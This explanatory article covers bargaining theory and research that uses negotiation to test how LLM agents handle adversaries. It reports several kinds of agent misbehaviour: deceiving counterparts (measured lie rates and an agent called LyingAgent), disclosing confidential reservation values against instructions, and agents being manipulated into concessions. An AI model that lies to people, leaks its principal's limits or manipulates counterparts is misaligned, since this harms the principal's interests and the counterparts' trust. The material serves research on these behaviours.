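# Negotiation as a test of how AI systems handle human adversaries

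## What bargaining is and how a bargain is scored

Bargaining, or negotiation, is a process in which parties who want different things exchange offers to find terms that each prefers to no agreement. People bargain over wages, house prices, supply contracts and treaties. The mathematician John Nash, whose work underlies much of the modern theory, described a bargaining situation in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) as one in which two people can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way." Both people want an agreement, but they disagree about its terms.

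Researchers now also have AI systems bargain with each other and with people to see how they behave when the other side has different interests. The researchers take most of their vocabulary from economics, and the sale of a used car is enough to introduce it.

### The bargaining range and the surplus

Suppose a seller will take no less than $14,000 for a used car, and a buyer will pay at most $20,000. Each figure is that party's reservation value, or limit, which is the worst terms the party should accept. The limit depends on the party's outside alternative, which is the best course of action open to it if the talks fail. (Books on negotiation call this the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".) The seller's alternative is to keep the car, which is worth $14,000 to the seller. The buyer's is to go without a car worth $20,000 to the buyer. At its reservation value, a party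 would do equally well by making the deal or taking its alternative.

Every price between $14,000 and $20,000 leaves both parties better off than no deal. These prices make up the bargaining range, which the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School calls the zone of possible agreement. Rowe points out in *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT course sheet, that the range can also be negative. If the seller's limit were $21,000, no price would suit both parties, and the talks should end without a deal, called an impasse, unless one party had reason to change its limit.

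At a price p, the seller gains p − $14,000 and the buyer gains $20,000 − p. The two gains add up to $6,000 whatever the price. This total is the surplus, which is how much better off the two parties together are with a deal than without one. At $18,000, the seller gets $4,000 of the surplus and the buyer gets $2,000.

### The Nash solution

The range leaves open which price the parties will choose. Nash wrote down conditions that an agreement between rational people should meet and proved that only one agreement meets them all. The parties should not settle on terms if other available terms would be better for both. If they would choose certain terms from a long list, they should choose the same terms from a shorter list that still contains them. Where their positions are identical they should gain equally, which is how Nash expressed the assumption of equal bargaining skill. The agreement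 that satisfies these conditions maximises the product of the two gains over no deal. For the car, the parties choose p to maximise

(p − 14,000) × (20,000 − p).

The product is zero at both ends of the range and largest in the middle, at $17,000. There each party gains $3,000, and the product is 9 million. At $16,000 the product is 2,000 × 4,000, or 8 million.

This calculation uses dollars, which is correct only if both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they value a sure $3,000 as highly as an even chance of $6,000. Nash's general formula multiplies utilities, numbers that represent how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another, including gambles. Suppose the seller is risk-neutral but the buyer dislikes risk, and the buyer's utility grows with the square root of the dollar gain. The product is then highest at a price of $18,000, which is $1,000 more than a risk-neutral buyer would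 pay.

Nash also assumed that each party knows the other's preferences fully. Real negotiators usually keep their limits private, which gives them a reason to mislead. An even split can still be a fair guide to what people do. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a comparison of human and AI negotiators, human pairs consistently settled at $230,000, the midpoint of the range, when the lowest price the seller would accept was $225,000.

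Suppose the buyer finds an identical car elsewhere for $18,000. The buyer now has no reason to pay this seller more than that, so the buyer's limit drops to $18,000. The range narrows to $4,000 and the equal split moves to $16,000, which saves the buyer $1,000 without buying the second car.

### Alternating offers and the value of patience

Nash left out the haggling, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled in 1982. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out the model and its extensions. One party proposes a division of the surplus. The other accepts, which ends the talks, or refuses and makes a counter-offer, and this can continue indefinitely. Gains lose value with delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain that comes one round later is worth 90% as much. Each party knows the other's limit and discount factor.

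Let both parties have a discount factor of 0.9, and let x be the share of the surplus that a party gets when it is the one proposing. A buyer who refuses the seller's offer becomes the proposer in the next round and gets x then, which is worth 0.9x now. So the seller has to offer the buyer 0.9x, has no reason to offer more, and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − 0.9x, which gives x = 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 52.6%.

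A seller who proposes first therefore gets about $3,158 of the $6,000, at a price of about $17,158, and the buyer gets $2,842. If the buyer proposes first, the price is about $16,842. In both cases the parties agree in the first round, but the price still depends on how much a delay would cost them.

If the buyer is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.8, the seller's share as first proposer becomes (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 71%, and the price rises to about $18,286. Each refusal shrinks the buyer's eventual gain by a fifth, so the buyer accepts less. In this model, Binmore and colleagues write, "it always pays to be more patient". The advantage of going first fades as the rounds get shorter. With a discount factor of 0.99 on both sides, the opening seller gets a price of only $17,015. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) proved in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic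 Modelling* that the result of alternating offers approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from a risk that the talks break down.

The form of the cost matters a good deal, however. If each round costs the seller a flat $50 and the buyer a flat $51, a seller who proposes first takes the entire surplus because of that one-dollar difference.

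The two theories also differ on how the buyer's second car affects the price. Under alternating offers, a threat affects the price only if the party making it would gain by carrying it out. The buyer already expects to gain $2,842 from this seller, and would gain only $2,000 by buying the other car for $18,000. The seller can therefore ignore the threat to leave, and the price stays at about $17,158, well above Nash's $16,000. If the other car cost $16,500, the buyer would gain $3,500 by going elsewhere, and the seller would have to match that price. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared the two predictions in the laboratory, and the alternating-offers prediction did better than the usual Nash calculation. The result depends on the assumption that a party hears one more offer before it can leave. Still, it gives a reason to question a negotiator, human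 or AI, that cuts its price whenever the counterpart (the other party in the talks) mentions a rival offer, since the concession may be unnecessary even when the rival offer is real.

### Enlarging the surplus

So far the parties have bargained over price alone, where one side's extra dollar is the other's loss. Most contracts contain other terms. Suppose the buyer and seller have agreed on a price and still have to settle the warranty and the delivery date. Each would like to have its own way on both, but they care to different degrees:

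| Value of getting one's way | Warranty | Delivery date |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 6 | 2 |
| Seller | 2 | 6 |

If the buyer and seller meet halfway on each issue, each gets half of 6 and half of 2, for a total of 4. If the buyer gets the full warranty and the seller chooses the delivery date, each gets 6. The combined total rises from 8 to 12 because each party concedes the issue it cares about less. Negotiation researchers call this kind of trade log-rolling.

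A deal is Pareto efficient if no other available deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. The trade is efficient, but splitting both issues in half is not, because the trade is better for both parties. An efficient deal can still be unfair. If the buyer wins both issues and the seller gets nothing, the deal is efficient because any improvement for the seller would make the buyer worse off. In the price-only sale, every price in the bargaining range is efficient.

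Nash's own example shows how money changes a bargain. Two people, Bill and Jack, barter nine small objects. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill gives up the ball, although it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because without money he has no way to compensate Jack that loses him less. If the numbers were dollars and the two could pay each other, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack $5, and each would gain $9.

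Large language model (LLM) agents, which are text-producing programs set up to pursue a goal over several turns, often miss trades of this kind. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) had five models negotiate 160 tasks that involved price and other terms, such as lease length or delivery speed. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two models with downloadable weights. They ran out of time in at most 8.2% of tasks, but their contracts left roughly 33% to 43% of the possible joint surplus unused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to an efficient deal most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, but many of those were lopsided. No model reached deals that were both efficient and reasonably even in more than 8.9% of cases.

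### How an AI system takes part

An LLM agent bargains by making and answering offers on behalf of a principal, the person or firm it represents. It usually receives its goal and limit as text. Liu and colleagues put each agent's price limit and preferences into the system prompt, standing instructions that the counterpart does not see, and told the agent to keep them confidential. In each round the agent wrote a message and a complete contract proposal, and the two sides reached a deal once both had proposed the same contract. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, gave their agents less guidance. They gave each agent its reservation value as a hard limit and left the wider strategy to the model. In each round the agent chose whether to offer, accept or reject.

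Principals can also write the instructions themselves. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote prompts for agents that all ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The researchers added standard instructions for each exercise, including a reminder that the agent could walk away. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's Claude model instead interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their answers went into a custom system prompt for each employee's agent, and the agents then traded real belongings without consulting anyone.

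An AI agent may act against a limit written into its prompt, whereas the holder of a bank card cannot exceed its spending cap. In *LLM Rationalis?*, some of the AI sellers, including GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini, often disclosed their reservation values early in the talks, against their instructions.

In an experiment with people, a human takes one role and an LLM agent takes the other. Vaccaro and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind alongside their competition, in which 259 people completed 1,550 negotiations against the submitted agents. Participants filled in a questionnaire after each negotiation and could then negotiate with a different agent. Those who finished at least five negotiations competed for prizes based on their average results, which gave them a reason to bargain seriously.

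### Scores

The simplest score is the deal rate, the proportion of talks that end in agreement. It says little about the quality of the deals. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 LLM agents against a simulated counterpart and found that the leading models closed nearly every deal that could be closed but differed in how much they got out of it. The researchers therefore also measured the agent's share of the surplus, which for a seller who gets $18,000 for the car is 4,000/6,000, or 67%. Counting an impasse as zero, they split the average share into two parts:

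average share of surplus = deal rate × average share when there is a deal.

An agent that always closes a deal and takes a 50% share averages 50%. An agent that closes 70% of the time and takes a 70% share averages 49%. The scores are almost the same, but the first agent may be giving in too easily and the second pushing too hard. Multiplying deal rate by share applies only to talks in which a deal is possible. When the bargaining range is negative, a high deal rate is a fault, and Zhang and colleagues count deals made in those talks separately as errors.

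Bargainers can also earn equal shares in different ways. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents built on GPT-4o earned as much surplus as human players. The humans limited themselves to fair trades, while the agents made generous proposals that the other side was likely to accept. A counterpart who noticed this generosity could exploit it.

Joint value is the total that both parties gain, usually given as a percentage of the most they could have gained together. Time can change it considerably, so *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, measures both the share of the possible surplus that the agents realise and the share left after a discount for each round of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a deal that realises the whole surplus after four rounds of delay scores 100% on the first measure and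 about 66% on the second.

Some researchers combine value and fairness in a single score. The main score that Liu and colleagues use includes four times the product of the two parties' shares, a version of Nash's formula that reaches 1 when the parties capture the whole surplus and split it equally. By that measure, a car price of $17,000 earns 1 and a price of $15,000 earns about 0.56, even though the buyer's agent has served its principal better at $15,000. Liu and colleagues also report separate buyer and seller scores, which are better measures of how well an agent defends its principal.

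The last common measure is the counterpart's satisfaction. Vaccaro and colleagues measured it with the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire that Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu developed in *What do People Value when they Negotiate?* It measures how people feel about the outcome, themselves, the process and the relationship. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) warn that the agent that claims the most value for itself, the one that creates the most joint value and the one that leaves the counterpart most satisfied may all be different. Results from the 2025 competition partly support this. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals and left their counterparts more satisfied, but claimed less of the value in the deals they reached.

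People also don't reliably notice when their own agent has done badly. Anthropic ran four test markets, and in two of them each employee was randomly assigned either the larger Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, where the median price was $12. Participants still rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the randomized markets and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the deals Haiku made.

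## The argument for studying adversarial interaction through negotiation

When an AI agent sells for a firm, its goal conflicts with the buyer's, and both sides know it. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how AI agents act, calls an agent in this position a contender. The review distinguishes contenders from manipulators, which appear to cooperate while steering people's beliefs, feelings or choices towards an outside goal. Most of its examples of manipulators come from social media, where AI agents push chosen topics, target susceptible users or spread unreliable information.

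On their account, a contender has to infer what a person prefers, resist manipulation and adapt its strategy during the exchange. They consider negotiation a valuable setting for studying this, and cite a 2023 car-price experiment in which AI negotiators used standard bargaining tactics but people still found ways to exploit them. The two roles can overlap, since an agent may be open about wanting a better price and still lie to get it.

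The review makes its case for negotiation in a few sentences. Together with the reasons that other researchers have given, it amounts to an argument with five premises:

1. The parties' interests conflict but also overlap, so an agent has to both compete and cooperate, unlike in chess or a shared task.
2. Each side knows things that the other does not, and can mislead.
3. The parties talk freely, so a person can try any tactic that words allow.
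4. Researchers can still score the outcome.
5. Researchers can make the task harder by changing the issues, the parties or the opponents.

If all five are true, a single negotiation can reveal both how skilfully an agent handles an adversary and where it is weak.

### Interests that conflict and overlap

Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, built games that let them control the mixture of conflict and common interest. In their main example, one LLM agent represents a landlord and another a tenant. The rent, which runs from $500 to $1,500, is a distributive issue because each $100 step moves a point from one side to the other. The length of the lease, which runs from 6 to 36 months, is a compatible issue because both sides score more for a longer lease, although neither can see the other's scores. If a game has two distributive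 issues and the sides rank them differently, the sides can trade concessions (log-rolling), and the researchers call the game integrative.

They also worked out how much the parties can gain by trading. If each side's weights on the distributive issues add up to 1, the most the two sides can earn together is the sum, over all the issues, of the larger of the two sides' weights. In the earlier example of the warranty and the delivery date, the buyer's weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the seller's are the reverse, so the sum is 1.5 and each side can earn 0.75. If the weights were identical, the sum would be 1, and one side could get more than 0.5 only if the other got less.

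The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's chat-bison and two models from Cohere. (Meta's LLaMA 2 models could not complete the simplest game.) Each model first negotiated with copies of itself, and all but the weaker Cohere model then negotiated with each other. Every model played both roles, speaking first in some games and second in others. The researchers counted an agreement when both agents' private notes listed the same terms as acceptable.

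Competitive and cooperative skill were distinct. In games against other models over one distributive issue, GPT-3.5 took 61% of the value in its agreements and GPT-4 took 46%. With one compatible issue, GPT-4 did best, at 87%. When copies of GPT-4 negotiated a compatible issue, they agreed in only 58% of games but captured 99% of the available value when they did. Copies of Claude 2 agreed in 75% of games but captured 61% of the value, so they often accepted middling terms when other terms would have given both sides more. None of the models was good at trading one issue for another. In the integrative games with two distributive issues, copies of the same model averaged between 0.45 and 0.56 in the deals they reached, while an even split of both issues gives 0.5.

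Newer models show a similar gap. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapted exercises from business-school negotiation courses. In a job-offer exercise, pairs of trained students realised 87% of the largest possible surplus on average. Two copies of GPT-5 realised 96%, but two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 realised only 80%, although *PieArena* places that model among the leaders when different models compete over several issues. A price-only exercise would not have revealed this weakness, because the parties' only common interest there is avoiding an impasse.

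### Private facts

In 2015, Gratch, DeVault and colleagues argued in *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans* that negotiation would be a good test for computer characters that converse with people. Negotiators hedge, obscure what they want and lie about it, and one who reveals too much without learning anything in return can be exploited.

In one example, the parties negotiate over three crates of records, two lamps and a painting that is worth nothing to one of them. That party can pretend to want the painting and then give it up in exchange for something it values.

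LLM agents also mislead their counterparts. Zhu and colleagues had a judge check transcripts for deception and reported lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates for xAI's models were in the single digits or low double digits.

A negotiation can be hard even when no information is hidden. When Davidson and colleagues let GPT-3.5 agents see each other's payoffs, the agreement rate rose only from 40% to 42.5%. Gratch and colleagues point out that people, too, often miss efficient deals when everything is public. A poor result therefore doesn't prove that an agent misread its counterpart or fell for a lie. To test for that, researchers would need to run the same negotiation with all the facts public and compare the results.

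### How open the talk is

The best-known contests between people and AI negotiators have limited how the two sides can communicate. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run since 2010, mostly with programs that exchange formal offers with other programs. In 2017 it added a league in which agents negotiate with people. *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) describes how a person and an agent had ten minutes to divide four kinds of item on a web page. Both sides valued the same kind most, but they ranked two of the others differently, so both could gain by trading. Each side also had an alternative to a deal, worth a set number of points.

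Each agent negotiated with 25 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. The people could make full or partial offers, state preferences and signal emotions, but could send only sentences from a preset list, while the agents could send any text. The organisers gave one prize for the points an agent scored and another for how much people liked it.

An entry called LyingAgent scored the most points, averaging 9.64 more than the organisers' baseline agent. It convinced people that it wanted the same items they did, and then conceded items that seemed valuable but were worth almost nothing to it. In the review's terms, it was a contender that used a manipulator's methods. Agent Cena, which opened by demanding 90% of the value and used aggressive messages, scored 6.86 more than the baseline. LyingAgent was the only agent that people did not like less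 as its share grew. Mell and colleagues conclude that people thought they were getting a fair deal when the split was closer to 70/30.

The lie also required a good opponent model, meaning an estimate of what the person wanted. When LyingAgent made many offers, it did better if the person had revealed a lot about their preferences and much worse if they had not. Most of the other agents gained nothing from this information.

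The league's results mostly concern what agents can do to people. They are less useful for judging whether agents can resist manipulation, because people could lie about their preferences but rarely did, and a preset list of sentences leaves no room for improvised tactics.

For the second league, the organisers had each person negotiate with the same agent three times, for seven minutes each, and counted only the agent's total points. They wanted to see whether aggressive or dishonest tactics would backfire when the parties met again. *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019) reports that an agent called Equalist won by trading favours between negotiations. It offered the person a very good deal in the first in return for one in the second, then bargained hard in the third, when there were no more negotiations to come. Equalist averaged 89.7 points, against 72.8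 for the baseline agent, and its score rose from 24.5 in the first negotiation to 36.1 in the second. A test with only one negotiation could not have revealed this strategy.

The 2020 league still consisted of three negotiations on the same platform, and Chawla and Lucas (2020) describe its winner in *Pilot*. In 2025, attendees at an AI conference completed 1,456 negotiations with agents in a pilot contest. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, report plans for a human-agent league that would probably use LLMs, and for a contest between agents that would reward them partly for deceiving their opponents.

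HUMAINE, another ANAC contest, was designed for spoken haggling. *HUMAINE* (Divekar, Su and colleagues, 2020) describes a room with a panoramic screen where two AI street vendors compete for one human customer. The customer speaks English and looks at the vendor they want to address. That vendor must answer, and the other must stay quiet until it hears a price, which it may then undercut.

The customer is buying ingredients for cakes and pancakes. According to the HUMAINE technical documentation, a vendor's score for each sale is its profit:

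profit = price − total cost of the ingredients sold.

If the ingredients for one cake cost a vendor $3 and the customer pays $5, the vendor earns $2. The customer's score is the value of the cakes and pancakes they can make. Unspent money and leftover ingredients add nothing to this score, so the customer has a reason to buy as well as to push prices down. Costs and values change at random from round to round, and no player can tell whether it has met an opponent before. The organisers expected the best agents to combine good calculation with social skills, such as being "subtly manipulative".

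There is little published evidence on how the agents performed. Thirteen students tried two simple vendors and rated the experience an average of 4.08 out of 5 for usability and 4.38 for likeability. The researchers did not measure whether customers could exploit the vendors. Customers may well have been able to, because each vendor cut the last price it had heard by a fixed amount until it reached its limit. The documentation also assumes that customers are unlikely to be deliberately confusing because they will want the agents to understand them, but someone trying to exploit an agent might have good reason to confuse it.

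Tests of LLM agents allow freer talk, but most still restrict what the agents can agree to. Davidson and colleagues let their agents write anything in messages of up to 64 words, but prohibited side payments and new issues. Those limits ruled out some common tactics, such as adding an extra to the deal at the last minute or offering a favour outside the contract.

### Scoring the outcome

These restrictions make it possible to calculate a score from the final terms alone. The best possible score can still be unclear. Davidson and colleagues give an example with two issues. The parties want the same thing on the first, which is worth 1 to party A and 2 to party B. They have to divide the second, which is worth 2 to A and 1 to B.

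If A gets all of the second issue, A earns 3 and B earns 2. This split gives the highest total and the highest product of the two payoffs, which is Nash's criterion when an impasse is worth zero. If A gets only two thirds of the issue, each side earns about 2.33, but the total is lower. An agent could sensibly insist on equality or maximise the total.

Correct play is even harder to define when the parties can talk freely. Rubinstein's formula gives each side's best offer when they can only propose, accept or refuse, but there is no comparable formula for a conversation in which either side can bluff, flatter or change the subject.

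Zhu and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a model can't memorise an answer key that doesn't exist. They rank models by how they do against each other. Each model i gets a skill estimate, θᵢ, and its expected share of the surplus against model j is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)),

with adjustments for who speaks first and which role each model plays. A model with a lead of 0.4 can expect about 60% of the surplus. The ranking depends on the opponents, though. If none of them ever tries a particular trick, the ranking can't show which models would fall for it.

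A single score can also partly reflect abilities that have little to do with handling an adversary. Copies of GPT-4 negotiating a rent would often come close to agreeing, with one at $900 and the other at $1,000, then move towards the middle so slowly that they ran out of time. When Davidson and colleagues showed GPT-4 which round it was in, its agreement rate rose by almost 50%.

Which model agrees most often also depends on how agreement is defined. Across all the games between copies of the same model, Claude 2 agreed most often, at 61%, with GPT-3.5 at 46%. When the researchers also required both agents to write a set closing phrase, Claude 2's rate fell to 26% and GPT-3.5 had the highest, at 40%. Part of the difference between the models came from whether they used the phrase.

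Zhu and colleagues address this problem by reporting arithmetic, obedience to instructions, lying and reputation separately from the payoff. This makes it easier to see why an agent did badly, but none of these measures shows whether it conceded for a bad reason. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same negotiation with and without a manipulative tactic.

### Making the test harder

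Fixed sets of questions become too easy as models improve. Davidson and colleagues argue that negotiation avoids this because the opponents improve too. Researchers can also make negotiations harder by adding issues. Copies of GPT-4 agreed in 75% of games with one distributive issue, 35% with two, and 5% when the sides also ranked the two issues differently. The effect was less regular for Claude 2, whose rates were 88%, 60% and 68%. Researchers can also add parties, as in HUMAINE or the multi-party games of Abdelnabi and colleagues.

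A harder negotiation is not necessarily a better test of dealing with adversaries. In ANAC's supply-chain league, agents run factories and bargain with many suppliers and customers at once. Aydoğan and colleagues report that the 2025 winners, like the previous year's, relied more on rules of thumb suited to that market than on complex opponent models. In the main league, where an agent bargained with several opponents in turn, the biggest problem was the memory needed to track all the possible combinations of deals. The added complexity tested cost control and computation more than the ability to read an opponent.

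### Capability and alignment together

Davidson and colleagues also claim that negotiation can test a model's capability and its alignment (how far it behaves as its developers and users intend) at the same time. They argue that useful abilities and harmful behaviour come from training on the same vast and uneven body of text, and that efforts to reduce the harm may also weaken the abilities. Testing capability or alignment alone could therefore mislead. A long exchange also gives rare kinds of bad behaviour more chances to appear.

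The researchers looked for signs of misalignment in the private notes that each agent wrote before its public messages. The notes listed the terms the agent would accept and, when the researchers asked, the terms it thought its counterpart would accept. If a tenant's agent noted that it would pay at most $900 and then offered $1,000, that counted as a failure of internal faithfulness. If it thought the landlord would accept $800 but offered $900, that counted as a failure of external faithfulness. The researchers also checked whether agents kept to word limits and used the right format.

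In games between copies of the same model, GPT-4 did best on these measures. It scored 0.91 for internal and 0.92 for external faithfulness, and it followed every instruction on length and format. However, its copies reached agreement in only 28% of games, less than half Claude 2's rate. Claude 2 kept within the word limit in only 9% of its messages. These results support measuring both instruction-following and success in bargaining, since a model can do well on one and poorly on the other.

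The results from games between different models are harder to interpret. GPT-4's score for keeping messages within the limit fell from 100% against its own copies to 81% against other models, while Claude 2's rose from 9% to 41%. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the better models improved the others' performance at some cost to their own. A simpler explanation may be that the scores pool both players' messages, which could produce these changes even if neither model influenced the other. Averaging GPT-4's score against its own copies with the mean score of its four opponents gives about 79%, and the same calculation for Claude 2 gives about 44%, both close to the reported figures.

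Faithfulness as defined here is also a limited measure of alignment, because it detects inconsistency between an agent's notes and its offers but can miss successful manipulation. If a counterpart lied about a rival offer and the agent lowered its demands in its notes before making an offer that was worse for itself, the agent would still count as faithful because the offer matched the notes.

### Low stakes and agreeable models

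The people in these studies usually have little to lose, and the model's stakes are only numbers in a prompt. In the human-agent league, participants received their pay whatever the outcome, and good results earned them tickets in a lottery for $10 credits. The incentives for students in *PieArena* were course credit, feedback and a lottery.

Defenders can reply that prizes, as in the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, at least give people a reason to bargain hard. They can also point to tests with skilled opponents. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, trained business students negotiated with GPT-5 over a property price in 89 completed sessions and over a job offer in 55, and GPT-5 did as well as the students or better. Some automated negotiations outside the laboratory also have real stakes. Vaccaro and colleagues note that Walmart began using an automated platform in 2022 to renegotiate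 supplier contracts that its staff could not handle one by one.

Low stakes probably make agents look safer than they are. Someone with a chance of winning $10 has little reason to spend days looking for a weakness in an agent, but a supplier with a large contract at stake might. If people beat an agent for small prizes, that is cause for real concern, but their failure to do so is much weaker evidence of how the agent would cope with a determined opponent.

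Another worry is that a model trained to be helpful may simply try to be agreeable. Davidson and colleagues tried to limit this by presenting each negotiation as a transcript, so that the counterpart's words did not reach the model as messages from a user. When they switched to direct dialogue, GPT-3.5's agreement rate rose from 44% to 49%, a small change that could have other causes.

A model that is too agreeable will also get worse deals for its principal in real negotiations, so a test should not remove the tendency altogether. But one poor result does not establish the limit of what a model can do. When Zhu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 extra steps for tracking the other side's preferences and planning its tactics, its copies realised 90% of the possible surplus in the job-offer exercise, up from 80%.

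### Attacks that need no consent

A deal requires both parties to agree, but many attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a password or tampering with a file, don't require agreement. Most of the activities that Zhang, Feng and colleagues list under manipulation don't either. For example, an AI agent can flood social media with misleading posts without anyone's agreement.

One argument for studying negotiation is that an agent's consent is becoming a more important target for attackers as firms give agents the authority to buy and sell. An attacker who can talk an agent into a bad contract doesn't need to break into its software. Negotiation also exposes excessive caution, because an agent that protects itself by refusing every offer earns its principal nothing more than the principal would have had without a deal.

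Some of the damage in a negotiation happens before any agreement. In *LLM Rationalis?*, the AI sellers that disclosed their reservation values weakened their position whether or not they later made a deal. Negotiation can therefore provide evidence about agents that people persuade, deceive or pressure into acting against their principals, but very little about attacks that bypass the agent's decisions.

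## Inferring what the other side wants

A seller who knows that a buyer cares more about the warranty than the delivery date can offer a better warranty in exchange for later delivery. Buyers often keep such preferences private, so the seller has to infer them from what the buyer offers, refuses and says. An estimate of the other side's preferences, limits and likely moves is called an opponent model.

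### The parts of an opponent model

*Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) surveyed two decades of research on negotiating programs. It found that the programs try to learn only four things about a counterpart: its preferences, the offers it would accept, its deadline and its strategy for making offers.

A counterpart's preferences include the terms it wants on each issue and how much each issue matters to it. A rough ranking of the issues is often enough to find a good trade. When only the price is open, the offers a counterpart would accept depend on its reservation value. Its strategy is the rule it follows when making offers, such as conceding little until the deadline is near.

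A negotiator's price limit, available time and bargaining style all affect the same offers, so people can easily mistake one for another. A buyer who refuses to go above $16,000 may have reached their limit, but they may also have plenty of time or be a hard bargainer.

Most methods for estimating a reservation value assume that negotiators make smaller concessions as they approach it. Suppose a seller asks for $19,000, then $17,500, $16,750 and $16,375. Each concession is half the last, and if the pattern continues the price will never fall below $16,000. A buyer might conclude that this is the seller's limit, but a seller with a limit of $14,000 could make the same offers. Baarslag and colleagues note that these methods rely on strong assumptions about the counterpart's strategy and have mostly worked only for negotiations over a single issue.

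A counterpart's strategy is especially hard to learn, since the counterpart may change it in response to the agent's offers. The agent may also have few offers to learn from. Two programs can exchange thousands of offers in under a minute, but two people may exchange only ten. People partly make up for this by talking about what they want.

### Learning from offers

Many programs use Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and raises the probability of the hypotheses that best predicted what happened. Suppose a seller thinks a buyer is equally likely to care most about the warranty or about delivery. In any round, a buyer who cares most about the warranty concedes on delivery with probability 0.8, and a buyer who cares most about delivery does so with probability 0.3. If the buyer concedes on delivery, the probability that the warranty matters most becomes

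(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73.

A second concession raises the probability to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09), or 88%, assuming each type of buyer decides independently in each round. If the buyer had refused to concede in the first round, the probability would have fallen to 22%.

The example takes the figures 0.8 and 0.3 as given, but a real agent has to get them from somewhere. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, derived them from assumptions about what negotiators want and how they concede. They assumed that the value of a contract to the counterpart is a weighted sum over the issues,

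u = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ,

where wᵢ is the importance of issue i and eᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how much the counterpart likes the proposed term. Each hypothesis ranks the issues and gives a simple shape to the preferences on each one: more is better, less is better, or some point in between is best. The ranking determines the weights. With two issues, they are 2/3 and 1/3.

Hindriks and Tykhonov also assumed that a negotiator opens with its ideal contract and then concedes steadily, so that its offer in round t is worth about 1 − 0.05t to it. A hypothesis becomes more probable when it gives the actual offer a value close to this prediction. The probability of an offer under a hypothesis is proportional to

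exp(−(u − u′)² / 2σ²),

where u is the offer's value under the hypothesis, u′ is the predicted value, and σ is how far the agent expects real offers to stray from the prediction.

Suppose that in round 4 a buyer asks for the full warranty but only half of what they want on delivery. The agent's model predicts an offer worth 0.8 to the buyer. This one is worth 0.83 if the warranty matters most to them and 0.67 if delivery does. With equal starting probabilities and σ = 0.1, this offer alone raises the probability that the warranty matters most to 70%. With σ = 0.05, it rises to 97%. The smaller σ lets the agent learn faster, but also makes it more vulnerable to a wrong assumption about how fast the buyer concedes. A buyer who cares most about delivery and concedes a little faster than expected could make the same offer, and the agent would be almost certain that the warranty mattered most.

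Hindriks and Tykhonov tested their opponent-modeling agent as the dealer in a negotiation with a buyer over four issues, with 810,000 possible contracts. Modeling the buyer helped both sides. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.83, compared with 0.64 for an agent that conceded without considering the buyer's priorities. The buyer, which used the same strategy in both cases, scored 0.76 against the modeling agent and 0.56 against the other. An agent that used public knowledge of the issues to make offers similar to the buyer's did almost as well, with 0.78 for itself and 0.77 for the buyer.

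The number of hypotheses grows quickly with the number of issues. With ten issues and only three possible shapes for each, there are about 214 billion. For larger negotiations, Hindriks and Tykhonov had the agent learn about each issue separately, using its current best guess about the others.

### Counting what changes

A simpler method is to count. An agent can assume that an issue is important to the counterpart if the counterpart rarely changes its position on it, and that the counterpart prefers the terms it asks for most often. Suppose a buyer makes ten offers, asks for an extended warranty in all of them and changes the delivery date in six of the nine revisions. The warranty stayed the same nine times and the delivery date three times, so weights proportional to those counts would be 0.75 for the warranty and 0.25 for the delivery date.

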